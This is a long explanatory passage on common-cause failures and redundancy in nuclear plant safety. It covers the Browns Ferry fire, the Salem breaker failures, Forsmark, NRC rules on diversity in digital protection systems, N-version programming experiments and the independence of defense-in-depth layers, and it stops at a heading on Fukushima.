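Distance and fire barriers protect against causes that spread through a place. An electrical standard from 1974, IEEE 384, called for trays carrying cables of different trains to be at least 3 feet apart horizontally and 5 feet vertically in most of the plant, unless a barrier stood between them. Inspectors can check these distances by following the cables, usually color-coded by train, from room to room. Barriers have to be tested in a furnace. To earn a three-hour rating, a sample must hold back a fire that reaches about 1,925°F (1,050°C) while its far side stays cool enough to protect the cables. A rating can be wrong if the test is poor. In 1992 the NRC warned owners that Thermo-Lag, a material that dozens of plants had wrapped around cables, could fail well before its rated time.

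Electrical isolation keeps a fault in one circuit from traveling into another. Safety equipment often has to send a signal to an ordinary computer or display, and a short circuit there could send damaging current back. An isolator prevents this by breaking the electrical path, for example by passing the signal as light. Manufacturers test an isolator by applying the highest voltage that could plausibly reach its ordinary side and checking that the safety side keeps working.

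Staggered testing means testing the trains at different times. If technicians test two trains on the first of each month, a flaw that disables both stays hidden for about 15 days on average. If they test one on the first and the other in the middle of the month, the flaw shows up after about a week on average, provided someone checks the second train when the first one fails. After a diesel generator fails, operating limits typically give owners 24 hours to show that the cause does not affect the other one, or to test it. Staggering also makes a tired crew less likely to repeat a mistake on both trains in one shift. Reviewers can verify the staggering from the test schedule and work records.

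Separate support systems give each train its own power, cooling water and air. In US plants each direct-current train normally has one battery and one or two chargers. Before a plant first starts, engineers can check for hidden connections by energizing one train with the others dead and seeing whether anything in a dead train comes on. Reactors at the same site sometimes share a support system. At Browns Ferry, Idaho National Laboratory notes, one direct-current system supplies all three reactors. The database counts failures one reactor at a time, and the laboratory plans a limited study of failures that spread from one reactor to another.

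### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, workers at Browns Ferry, a boiling-water reactor plant operated by the Tennessee Valley Authority, were adding cables through the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room below the control room. They had opened the permanent seal and stuffed the gap with temporary foam, which an NRC bulletin described as highly combustible. One worker held a lit candle near the foam to check for air leaks. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the worker's side, so any leak would carry air away from the worker and into the wall. The foam caught fire, and the fire spread through the wall and along the cables.

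NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence at Unit 1:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:20 pm | The fire starts |
| About 12:40 pm | Controls and instruments for emergency cooling begin to behave erratically |
| 12:51 pm | The operator shuts the reactor down |
| 12:54 pm | Electrical boards that supply cooling systems lose power |
| 1:00 pm | The main steam valves close, which cuts off the condenser and the steam-driven feedwater pumps |
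| 1:20 pm | Operators open relief valves to lower the pressure, so that condensate booster pumps can supply water |
| 6:00 pm | The relief valves lose their control air and close, and the pressure rises again |
| 9:50 pm | Operators regain control of the valves and the booster pumps resume |
| Next morning | Normal shutdown cooling starts, at 4:30 or 9:10 am (the record gives both times) |

The water normally stood 5.08 meters above the fuel, but it fell to 1.22 meters above the fuel while the pressure was coming down. Between 6:00 and 9:50 pm, only the small pumps that serve the control rod drives could still push water into the vessel.

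The fire lasted over six hours according to Lochbaum's *An Electrical Cable Fire at the Quad Cities Nuclear Plant* (2014), and seven and a half hours according to *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear* by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. NIRS also reports that the fire destroyed more than 1,600 cables. Accounts also differ on how close the core came to damage. CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, maintains that Unit 1 lost its entire emergency core cooling system and came close to a meltdown. According to an article reprinted in the NRC's record, the core had enough water throughout, and operators had further options, such as Unit 2's control rod drive pump.

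Both accounts are consistent with the use of condensate booster pumps to supply cooling water. These pumps belong to the ordinary power-generating side of the plant, and a licensing analysis would have given them no credit. The safety-related systems failed together because their cables ran close to each other, a weakness that would have appeared on a map of the cables but not on a diagram of the redundant pumps. Part of the damage spread through indicator-lamp wires, which the designers had not kept separate because they had not treated them as safety-related.

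### The fire rules

Fire protection standards existed before the fire. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists General Design Criterion 3 of 1971, which requires designers to minimize the probability and effects of fire, and a guide on physical separation that explained how to comply with IEEE 384. The guide dates from 1974, after Unit 1 had first run in 1973. The criterion named no distances, and those in IEEE 384 mainly addressed a cable that catches fire through its own electrical fault, which is a less severe test than burning foam that ignites a whole stack of trays.

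A special review group reported in February 1976 in Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*. In 1980 the NRC issued section 50.48 and Appendix R to Part 50, which set much more specific requirements for the older plants. Where two trains needed for shutdown share a fire area outside the containment, the owner must protect one of them in one of three ways:

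- a barrier between the trains that withstands fire for three hours;
- at least 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier around one train, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

If none of these is practical, the owner needs another way to shut down the plant that does not depend on the area. The analyst assumes that the fire disables unprotected equipment and cables in the area, however unlikely that is, and the plant must still be able to shut down. This test is deterministic, like the single-failure criterion, but the analyst assumes the loss of a room's unprotected equipment instead of a single component. The analyst generally does not assume an unrelated equipment failure in addition to the fire.

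The fixed distances fitted existing buildings poorly, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Since 2004 owners have been able to choose a fire-protection program based on the NFPA 805 standard, which uses risk assessment to decide which departures matter. This may direct money to the rooms where fire would do the most harm, but it relies on estimates of how often fires start and how far they spread.

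### Two breakers that did not open at Salem

At Salem Unit 1, a pressurized-water reactor in New Jersey, the current that held up the control rods passed through two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. On February 25, 1983, during a startup at about 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signaled both breakers to open, but neither did. About 25 seconds later an operator tripped the reactor by hand, and the rods fell.

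Computer records then showed that both breakers had also failed to open on an automatic signal three days earlier. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

The automatic signal cut the current to an undervoltage device, which was supposed to release the breaker's latch. The manual switch did this too, but it worked because it also energized a separate coil that forced the breaker open. The undervoltage devices on both breakers had stuck through wear, dirt and poor lubrication. The manufacturer had issued lubrication instructions, but the plant had not made them part of its maintenance, and its paperwork had treated recent work on the breakers as not safety-related. The protection system had spare sensors and logic, but all its automatic signals depended on two poorly maintained devices of the same design.

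The NRC fined the owner $850,000. It also required plants with such breakers to connect the automatic signal to the second coil and to test the two mechanisms separately. A test that uses both at once can succeed while one is stuck, just as testing two relay contacts together can hide a welded one.

### The rule on transients without shutdown

Regulators had worried about anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) for more than a decade, because a reactor whose control rods don't go in keeps making far more heat than its shutdown cooling can remove. According to the NRC staff draft *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses* (Ernst, 1978), the Atomic Energy Commission's staff aimed in 1973 for no more than one serious accident per 1,000 years across an assumed 1,000 reactors, or $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year, and allotted a tenth of that to ATWS. The 1978 draft relaxed the ATWS limit to about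 $10^{-6}$, partly because it expected closer to 500 reactors. Even with the looser limit, the staff concluded that existing designs would need changes.

Ernst's draft also explains why the staff did not write a deterministic rule like the one for pipe breaks. Such a rule would be easy to understand and enforce, but it would ignore how likely the events were, and some in the industry considered it excessively conservative. A rough calculation shows why spare breakers could not easily reach the target. Suppose each of two breakers fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 100 million demands. If 1% of failures are shared, both fail about once in a million demands, and five transients a year would give $5\times10^{-6}$ per reactor-year. Not all such events would end in serious harm, but this rate leaves no margin, and a third breaker of the same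 kind would restore very little.

The NRC issued section 50.62 in 1984, the year after Salem. It mainly requires diversity:

| Reactors | Required addition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All pressurized-water reactors | Equipment diverse from the trip system that starts emergency feedwater and trips the turbine | Keep removing heat and limit the rise in pressure |
| Pressurized-water reactors by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox | A diverse shutdown system as well | Drop the rods by another route |
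| Boiling-water reactors | A diverse way to insert the rods, automatic trip of the recirculation pumps, and enough boron injection | Insert the rods, or cut the power with steam bubbles and then stop the reaction with boron |

Westinghouse's pressurized-water reactors did not have to add a second shutdown system, because analyses showed that their pressure would rise less. The rule generally does not require the added equipment to meet the single-failure criterion or the full safety-related standard. Adding a system of a different design, even one built to ordinary standards, reduces the risk of a common-cause failure more than adding another copy of the original.

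### Forsmark, a plant with four trains

Forsmark 1 in Sweden is a boiling-water reactor with four safety trains, each with about half the required capacity. On July 25, 2006, switching work in the grid yard outside the plant caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the grid, and for about a second its own generators drove the voltage on its internal network to about 120% of normal.

Each train had an uninterruptible power supply, in which a rectifier converts alternating current to direct current to charge a battery, and an inverter converts it back to alternating current for instruments and controls. If the rectifier stops, the inverter should draw on the battery. In trains A and B, the surge triggered protective shutdowns of both the rectifier and the inverter, so the batteries were charged but could not supply the alternating-current equipment.

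All four emergency diesel generators started when their boards lost the normal supply. The generators in trains A and B could not connect, because their speed signals needed the alternating current that had just failed. The control room lost many of its displays, and two relief valves opened and let steam out of the reactor. Trains C and D worked and kept the water well above the fuel. Operators restored power to A and B by hand about 22 minutes later.

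The plant lost two of its four half-size trains, and the remaining two, C and D, were exactly enough, as designed. But the design allowed for losing one train to a failure and another to repair, and a single disturbance had used up both allowances. If C or D had been out for maintenance, the core would have had half the intended cooling until operators restored the others. The power supplies in C and D were of the same type as those that failed, and may have stayed on only because of small differences in load or voltage. A surge of a slightly different size might have stopped all four trains.

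Assuming in a licensing analysis that the grid fails would not necessarily reveal this flaw. If the analyst models the failure as voltage falling to zero, the batteries take over and the diesels start, but at Forsmark the voltage rose first. The owner changed the protection settings so that a surge would not shut off the inverters along with the rectifiers, and gave the diesels' speed signal a power supply that did not depend on the inverters. Other Swedish reactors stayed offline for weeks while engineers checked whether their power supplies had the same weakness.

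## Diversity when all trains run the same software

At Forsmark, two of the four identical power supplies may have kept running only because their loads differed slightly. Identical copies of a computer program differ even less. Given the same inputs and stored values, every copy computes the same result, even if that result is wrong.

This matters most in the protection system. In a digital version, each of its four channels typically converts sensor readings to numbers, which a program compares with preset limits. Suppose the programmer did not allow for a temperature reading above the sensor's normal range, and the program crashes when it gets one. The reactor may run for years without such a reading. Then an accident pushes the temperature out of range in all four channels within seconds, and none of them sends a shutdown signal. The beta factor for such a flaw is close to 1, so four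 copies fail about as often as one.

### Faults that wait for the right inputs

A pump becomes more likely to fail as it wears, but NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002* explains that logic does not degrade in this way. The system fails when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers a fault already in the logic.

According to a 1994 NRC report, engineers usually attributed common-cause failures in older analog protection systems to slow processes such as corrosion or early wear. Staggered testing can catch these in time, but it does little against a software flaw, which is in every channel from installation and may not show up when technicians test with ordinary values.

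Testing can rule out a flaw only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is feasible only for very simple devices. If a program reads three sensors and each reading can take 4,096 values, there are about 69 billion combinations. At 1,000 tests per second, testing them all would take more than two years. With ten sensors the number rises to about $10^{36}$, and neither figure includes sequences.

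Software also makes shared causes of failure harder to see. NRC's *Research Information Letter 1101* points out that a reviewer can readily see the pipes and wires connecting older systems, but digital connections are less obvious and can undermine the benefit of separate trains. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, states that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software.

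### The four points of 1993

The General Design Criteria of 1971 listed concurrent failures of redundant protection equipment among the matters that still needed work. The NRC began receiving applications with digital protection systems later that decade. In April 1993 its staff proposed a policy in a paper numbered SECY-93-087, and in July the Commission approved a modified version. NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out four points:

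1. The applicant must assess the system's defense in depth and diversity to show that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must analyze each postulated common-cause failure together with each event in the accident analysis, and show that the design has enough diversity for that event.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that serves instead. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect both.
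4. The control room must have displays and manual controls, independent of the safety computers and diverse from them, with which operators can start the critical safety functions.

Under the second point, an applicant could not avoid the analysis by arguing that its software was well written. The analyst assumes that the software fails, much as in the single-failure analysis, but this failure can disable every channel at once.

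The Commission softened the staff's proposal by treating these failures as beyond the design basis, so analysts may use best-estimate methods, which start from realistic plant conditions. The Commission also let ordinary equipment serve as the diverse means if it is good enough for the job. It explained below the fourth point that it had removed the requirement for "safety grade" displays and controls, but the point itself still contains that requirement. NRC reviewers do not enforce it.

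### How reviewers apply the policy

NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), part of the Standard Review Plan, describes the review method. Reviewers first check how important the system is to safety. A system that shuts down the reactor needs a full assessment, while a chiller that cools the control room can have a less rigorous one.

The applicant then divides the system into blocks, such as a computer or a software routine, whose internal failures should not spread to other blocks. If several functions use the same software block, the analyst assumes that one flaw can disable all of them. The applicant may rule out a common-cause failure by showing that the system has enough internal diversity, by testing it exhaustively, or by another justified method. One possibility is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the software and moves equipment to a safe position if the program stops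 responding.

For each failure that remains, the analyst combines it with each event in turn and works out what the plant can still do. The rules are easier to meet than those of the single-failure analysis, as a comparison based on the Branch Technical Position and an older NRC summary shows:

| | Single failure | Software common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Conservative | Realistic |
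| Loss of the grid | Added to other events | Analyzed as an event on its own |
| Equipment that gets credit | Safety-related equipment that survives the failure | Any unaffected equipment of sufficient quality, with no spare required |
| Limit for an expected disturbance | Cladding intact, pressure within 110% of design | Dose within 10% of the guideline value, coolant boundary intact |
| Limit for a postulated accident | Dose within the guideline value, core still coolable | Dose within the guideline value, coolant boundary and containment intact |

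Software can also start equipment when it isn't needed. Reviewers treat this as a separate event and don't assume another accident happens at the same time. They also consider partial failures. If one emergency cooling train starts while the display falsely shows that all of them have started, operators may take longer to recognize the problem than if none had started.

### One analysis: feedwater stops at full power

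Suppose the main feedwater pumps stop in a pressurized-water reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat, a disturbance that a plant should expect. One digital system contains the logic for both reactor shutdown and emergency feedwater, and the analyst assumes that a flaw stops both signals.

The steam generators in this example hold 180 tonnes of water. Boiling a kilogram of it takes about 1.5 MJ, so at full power they lose 2 tonnes per second and would be dry in 90 seconds. Heat would then build up in the reactor coolant and drive up its pressure. The analyst lists the equipment that could prevent this:

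| Remaining equipment | What it does | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate equipment installed under the rule on transients without shutdown (ATWS) | Starts emergency feedwater, trips the turbine and, at this plant, drops the rods by another route | That the same flaw cannot affect it, and that it responds to this event |
| Hard-wired shutdown switch in the control room | Drops the rods | That its wires join the circuit downstream of the faulty computers, and that operators have working displays and enough time |
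| Spring-loaded safety valves | Limit the coolant pressure | That they open without a signal from the computers |

If the ATWS equipment drops the rods after 30 seconds, the steam generators still hold about 120 tonnes of water. Decay heat alone would take roughly an hour to boil that away, and emergency feedwater would have started long before then. The fuel stays covered, the coolant boundary holds, and the dose outside the plant should be far below the limit of 2.5 rem (10% of 25 rem), so the plant passes for this event.

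The result is less clear if the ATWS equipment cannot drop the rods, as at many Westinghouse plants. The turbine still trips and emergency feedwater still starts. As the coolant gets hotter and thinner, it slows fewer neutrons, so the power falls even without the rods, but the pressure rises first. American ATWS analyses have usually compared the peak pressure with a limit of about 3,200 psi. Normal pressure is about 2,250 psi. The effect of hotter coolant is generally weakest when the fuel is fresh, so the result depends on the point in the fuel cycle the analyst assumes.

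The same plant could fail the analysis for a large pipe break, because the ATWS equipment does not start the injection pumps and operators would probably be too slow to start them. The applicant could add a second system to start the pumps, or argue that operators would detect a leak and shut the plant down before the pipe broke. The Branch Technical Position accepts that argument as a possible justification if an analysis of the pipe and the leak detectors supports it.

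### The risk-informed option of 2023

Under the 1993 policy, a failure that could disable an important safety function required a diverse backup even if the function was hardly ever needed. Dorman (2022) asked the Commission to let applicants use risk assessment instead, in the staff paper *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076). The Commission approved this with edits on May 25, 2023, and Veil (2023) gave NRC staff the revised text in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. The applicant may now show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not risk significant. A diverse backup is mandatory only if the failure is risk significant and other measures are inadequate. Applicants may still use the older best-estimate approach.

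The Commission gave applicants more flexibility on the control room than its staff had proposed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted risk assessment to apply to the fourth point as well. The staff thought this impractical because operators would need independent controls to step in if the computers failed. The Commission's text still refers to "risk-informed critical safety functions" and lets applicants propose a different approach if the design is equally safe.

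Dorman explained that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. The simplest method therefore sets the probability to 1, so the risk assessment assumes the software fails whenever the plant needs it. The failure does not count as risk significant if this assumption adds less than $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year to core damage frequency and less than $10^{-7}$ to the frequency of a large early release. The applicant must still show adequate defense in depth and safety margins.

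Suppose a large pipe break happens once in 200,000 reactor-years and no backup can start the pumps in time. If the software is assumed to fail whenever the break occurs, the failure adds $5\times10^{-6}$ per reactor-year, which makes it risk significant. The Branch Technical Position also accepts a conservative failure probability below 1 if the applicant provides a technical basis. A value of 0.1 would reduce the increase to $5\times10^{-7}$ and could remove the need for a second system, so the whole decision would depend on that value. Dorman had written that the staff could not yet approve such reductions on the basis of design quality for the most important systems, so reviewers should ask where the 0.1 comes from.

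The frequency thresholds in the NRC's July 2026 proposal could also be hard to apply to software flaws, because applicants would struggle to estimate how often such a flaw starts equipment by mistake.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

A diverse backup can itself be a computer program. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. The method relies on the programs failing independently.

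John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, drawn separately for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared every result with that of a heavily tested reference program.

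Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs often failed on the same input, with as many as eight failing together. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

The average version failed 700 times in a million runs. If failures were independent, at least two of three such versions would fail together about

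$$3p^2 = 3\times(0.0007)^2 \approx 1.5\times10^{-6}$$

of the time, or once or twice in a million runs. Groups of three actually failed about 40 times in a million. Voting made the result about 17 times more reliable than a single program, whereas independence would have made it nearly 500 times more reliable.

The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. People working separately tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, such as boundary conditions. Different errors in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same unusual input.

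### The criticisms and the reply

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected that students had written the programs casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own work, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 compared well with industrial software. That rate was far lower than the 0.27 in one of Kelly's own experiments, although they conceded that his test inputs may have been unusually hard.

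Avizienis and Lyu also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, and that they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence.

The best evidence on this dispute came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), a NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Kelly were both co-authors, so the study is hard to dismiss as the work of one side.

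Joseph's better point was that the experiment counted a group as failing when a majority of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. A voter would detect the disagreement, and some systems can then move to a safe state. Swedish railways used two programs for signals in the Gothenburg area and switched the lights to red if the results differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed to do its job. For a reactor, whether disagreement counts as a failure depends on the function. Dropping the rods is usually a safe response to disagreement, but opening a relief valve or starting an injection pump can cause an accident or make one worse.

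The programs were small and the programmers mostly inexperienced, so the factor of 17 does not carry over to a nuclear plant. But anyone who claims that two programs fail independently has to show it, which is very difficult. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high reliability. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 demands, independence implies a joint failure once in 100 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million realistic tests without a joint failure.

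Cost used to limit N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the idea again. The versions may still fail together, especially if one model writes them all.

### Different teams, algorithms, signals and technology

Knight and Leveson varied the programmers but kept the specification and the programming language the same. A designer can vary much more:

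| What differs | Flaws it can protect against | What the versions may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Individual slips and misreadings | The specification, and the hard places where most people make mistakes |
| Algorithms | A formula that breaks down for certain values | The inputs and the specification |
| Measured signals | A misleading sensor, or an unusual value that crashes one routine | The computer and operating system, if the same machine processes both signals |
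| Technology | A flaw in a chip, compiler or operating system | The requirements, if both devices follow the same wrong ones |

Routines that use different signals differ in their inputs as well as their programs. After a loss of feedwater, one routine can monitor the water level in the steam generators while another monitors the coolant pressure. A value that crashes the first may never reach the second. If the designer also puts them on separate computers, a crash in one need not stop the other. Using a different technology goes further, because a backup built from relays shares no software with the main system.

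Combining several of these differences usually gives the strongest protection, but small shared parts can undo it. Under the Branch Technical Position, an applicant can use diversity inside a digital system to rule out a common-cause failure only if the diverse parts share no power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat the safety function. The parts also must not share engineering or maintenance tools that could affect them all. Otherwise, one technician's laptop could load the same faulty setting into two programs written by different teams.

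No accepted scale measures how much diversity is enough. An NRC research report from 2010 offers a way to score diversity, but the Branch Technical Position says that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only basis for a decision. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), regulators abroad also agree that plants need diversity, but they accept different ways of showing that a design has dealt with common-cause failure.

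## Keeping the layers independent of one another

Separation and diversity keep the trains of one system from failing together, but a plant also has to avoid losing a layer of defense together with the layer that backs it up. Suppose its two emergency feedwater pumps stand in separate rooms and run on separate generators, so the trains are independent. If the signal that starts them comes from the same sensors that regulate the normal water supply, one sensor fault can upset the plant at level 2 and keep level 3 from detecting the upset.

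In its submission to the UK regulator on the BWRX-300, a boiling-water reactor of about 300 MW of electricity, GE Vernova distinguishes four kinds of dependency. Functional dependencies come from a shared power source, cooling system or fluid, and spatial ones from a shared location. Inherent dependencies come from a shared working principle, and human ones from the same people designing, maintaining or operating several items.

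Designers often have good reasons for letting layers share parts of the plant. An extra water-level sensor needs another connection to the reactor vessel, and that connection can leak. The sea may be the only large heat sink nearby, and a single control room lets the crew see the whole plant at once.

### Sensors that serve both control and protection

General Design Criterion 24 allows the control systems of level 2 and the protection system of level 3 to share components. But if a control component fails, or a shared protection component fails or is out of service, what remains must still meet every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for the protection system.

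If the control and protection systems share a steam generator water-level sensor and it sticks at a high reading, the control system closes the feedwater valve and the real level drops. The stuck channel will never signal a shutdown. One fault has therefore started the disturbance and disabled a channel that should respond to it. The analyst must still assume an additional single failure.

| Protection channels (two must agree to shut down) | After the shared sensor sticks | After a further single failure | Shutdown? |
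|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Two | One | No |
| Four | Three | Two | Yes |

With three channels, the designer can give the control system its own sensor, or have it use the middle of the three readings so that one stuck sensor cannot move the valve. Even four channels are too few if technicians have bypassed one for testing, because only one working channel would remain. If they instead set the tested channel to call for shutdown, one more vote is enough to shut down the reactor.

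The IAEA's design standard SSR-2/1 is broader than Criterion 24, which does not cover cooling water, staff or the equipment for severe accidents. It requires all the levels to be "independent as far as is practicable". A 2016 revision specifies that the features for accidents with melted fuel, in particular, should be independent of the safety systems that have already failed by then.

In *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), the Western European regulators' association, WENRA, set out seven common positions for new plants, including one on independence between levels of defense. WENRA calls for independence to the extent reasonably practicable, through diversity, physical separation and functional isolation. It also splits level 3 into single initiating events and multiple failures, such as a loss of offsite power in which the emergency diesels also fail, and calls for the equipment for multiple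 failures to be independent of the equipment for single initiating events.

### What "as far as practicable" means

No plant can have fully independent layers. Every way of stopping the chain reaction has to act on the same core, and all the layers stand on one site and belong to one company. Level 1, the quality of design and construction, underlies all the others, so a mistake there, such as underestimating the worst flood, can undermine every later layer. GE Vernova, for example, uses that quality to justify assuming only a single failure in the level 3 analysis.

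In practice, the applicant must explain each exception to the independence of the layers. GE Vernova has committed to describe, assess and justify exceptions, and to give more attention to the reliability of equipment that serves several layers. UK law also requires the designer to take a measure that reduces risk unless its cost, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Timing also matters because adding a second set of cable routes costs far more in a finished building than on a drawing. The *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns that if the designer waits for a UK construction project, the design may be too mature to change without significant cost and delay.

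### A matrix of layers and shared supports

A reviewer can look for shared supports by making a table with a column for each layer and a row for each thing the layers depend on. The table below is for a hypothetical older pressurized-water plant on a coast. Level 1 has no column because it affects every entry.

| Support | Level 2: normal control | Level 3: safety systems | Level 4: severe accident | Level 5: emergency response |
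|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Four protection channels, through isolators | The same four channels | Containment pressure and radiation monitors | Readings sent from the plant |
| Alternating current | Grid | Grid, or diesels A and B | Grid, or diesels A and B | Local grid, own generator |
| Batteries | Ordinary batteries | Safety batteries A and B | Safety batteries A and B | Own batteries |
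| Cooling water | Sea, through the main intake | Same intake, separate pumps | Same pumps as level 3 | None |
| Control point | Main control room | Main control room or remote shutdown panel | Main control room | Off-site center |
| People | Shift crew | Shift crew | Shift crew and on-site engineers | Local officials, advised by the plant |
| Location | Turbine building | Basement next door | Same basement | A few kilometers away |

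The reviewer crosses out one entry at a time, wherever it appears, and checks which layers still work. A repeated entry is acceptable if at least one layer works without it. The four sensor channels pass for this reason, provided they meet Criterion 24. Losing the safety batteries disables the instruments and valve controls of both levels 3 and 4, as does flooding the basement. The designer could give level 4 its own battery on higher ground. The applicant could also argue that the loss is too unlikely to matter, but the reviewer should then ask for evidence about floods and fires as well as battery failures.

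### The defense lines of the BWRX-300

The BWRX-300 submission calls its layers defense lines and splits the fourth in two. Line 4a acts if line 3 fails, before the core is damaged. Line 4b limits the release after core damage, with containment venting, boron injection and portable pumps and power supplies. The lines that protect the core have the following control systems and targets:

| Line | Task | Control system | Target failure rate |
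|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep power, pressure and water level normal | Reactor control and anticipatory protection systems | 1 in 100 demands |
| 3 | Shut down, isolate the vessel, start the isolation condensers | Primary protection system | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4a | Do the same by diverse means | Diverse protection system | 1 in 1,000 |

The single-failure criterion removes one component from a line of defense. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.2* (2025) goes further. It assumes that all the functions a line would use against an event fail together, then checks whether the next line can handle the event. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.5* (2025) analyzes three versions of the loss of the grid. In the mildest, everything else works. In the second, line 2 fails and the analysis credits only line 3, with a single failure in its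 safety-related equipment. In the third, the hydraulic system that drives in the control rods fails, and electric motors insert the rods more slowly. The motors need a power source that survives the loss of the grid, so the reviewer would want to know which one.

The company estimates how often such a sequence occurs by multiplying the frequency of the event by the target failure rates. For a disturbance that happens once in ten years, the failure of lines 2 and 3 has a frequency of

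$$0.1\times10^{-2}\times10^{-4}=10^{-7}\ \text{per reactor-year}$$

The multiplication is valid only if the lines fail independently. If both relied on one item that failed once in 100,000 demands, the frequency would be

$$0.1\times(10^{-6}+10^{-5})\approx 1.1\times10^{-6}$$

or eleven times higher. The company also leaves out two simultaneous common-cause failures in independent and diverse technologies, so that exclusion needs the same independence.

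ONR found three places where this independence needed more evidence. One is the isolation condensers, which cool the reactor and limit its pressure in several lines of defense. They condense reactor steam in heat exchangers submerged in pools of water and return the water by natural circulation. Any one of the three condensers is enough in a design-basis accident, and either of two mechanically different valves can start each one. But the design has no safety relief valves, and the risk model leaves out the possibility that natural circulation fails after the valves open. The company is adding another pressure-control device for disturbances in which the control rods fail to insert, but it is on the same three condenser trains.

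The second place is the control rods. Several lines of defense rely on them, although different signals and control systems insert them. ONR noted that Canada's regulator had also asked for more support for the claim that the rods are highly reliable.

The third is the pair of protection systems in lines 3 and 4a. According to ONR's *Demonstration of independence and diversity in the BWRX-300 I&C architecture* (2025), the company first considered hard-wired analog equipment for the diverse system, then chose a different digital platform because analog equipment took more space and power and gave off more heat. Every power reactor operating or under construction in the UK has a protection layer without software, and in the earlier British assessments of new designs, each vendor changed its design to include one. ONR's guidance says that whether the reliability figures of two complex computer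 systems can be multiplied "remains an open question", and the Knight and Leveson experiment leads to the same conclusion. It is therefore uncertain whether the company's targets of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 can be multiplied.

ONR asked for a work plan, an account of the design's diversity, an analysis of shared cybersecurity weaknesses and a justification for the choice of technology. It accepted the plan in 2025. The company has deferred the other three because it does not intend to enter the next stage of the British assessment. ONR found no fundamental shortfall and saw no reason in principle why the company could not make an adequate case for independence, but the company has yet to do so.

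Passive cooling removes some of the supports that the layers share. According to an NRC staff evaluation, the applicant expects the BWRX-300 to need no operator action for 72 hours in a design-basis accident, so a failure in the control room would matter less during that time.

### The station-blackout rule

In most operating plants, levels 2 to 4 all use alternating current. The single-failure analysis assumes the loss of the grid and one diesel generator, but not both generators. Suppose the grid fails once in 30 years, each of two diesels fails once in 50 demands, and 1.4% of those diesel failures have a common cause that disables both, which is the US estimate for diesels that fail while running. Both diesels would then fail in about 1 of 1,500 grid losses, causing a total blackout about once in 45,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors would have one roughly every 450 years on average.

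In 1988 the NRC issued section 50.63, the station-blackout rule, which requires each plant to keep its core cooled and its containment intact for a specified time without alternating current, and then recover. The time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses grid power and how long restoring it would probably take. Most plants had to cope for four or eight hours. They could rely on steam-driven pumps and batteries, or install another generator that was unlikely to fail along with the others.

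The rule does not require the analyst to assume an additional single failure or accident, or the loss of power that the batteries supply through inverters. An owner could therefore comply with a plan that depended entirely on the batteries.

### The loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi

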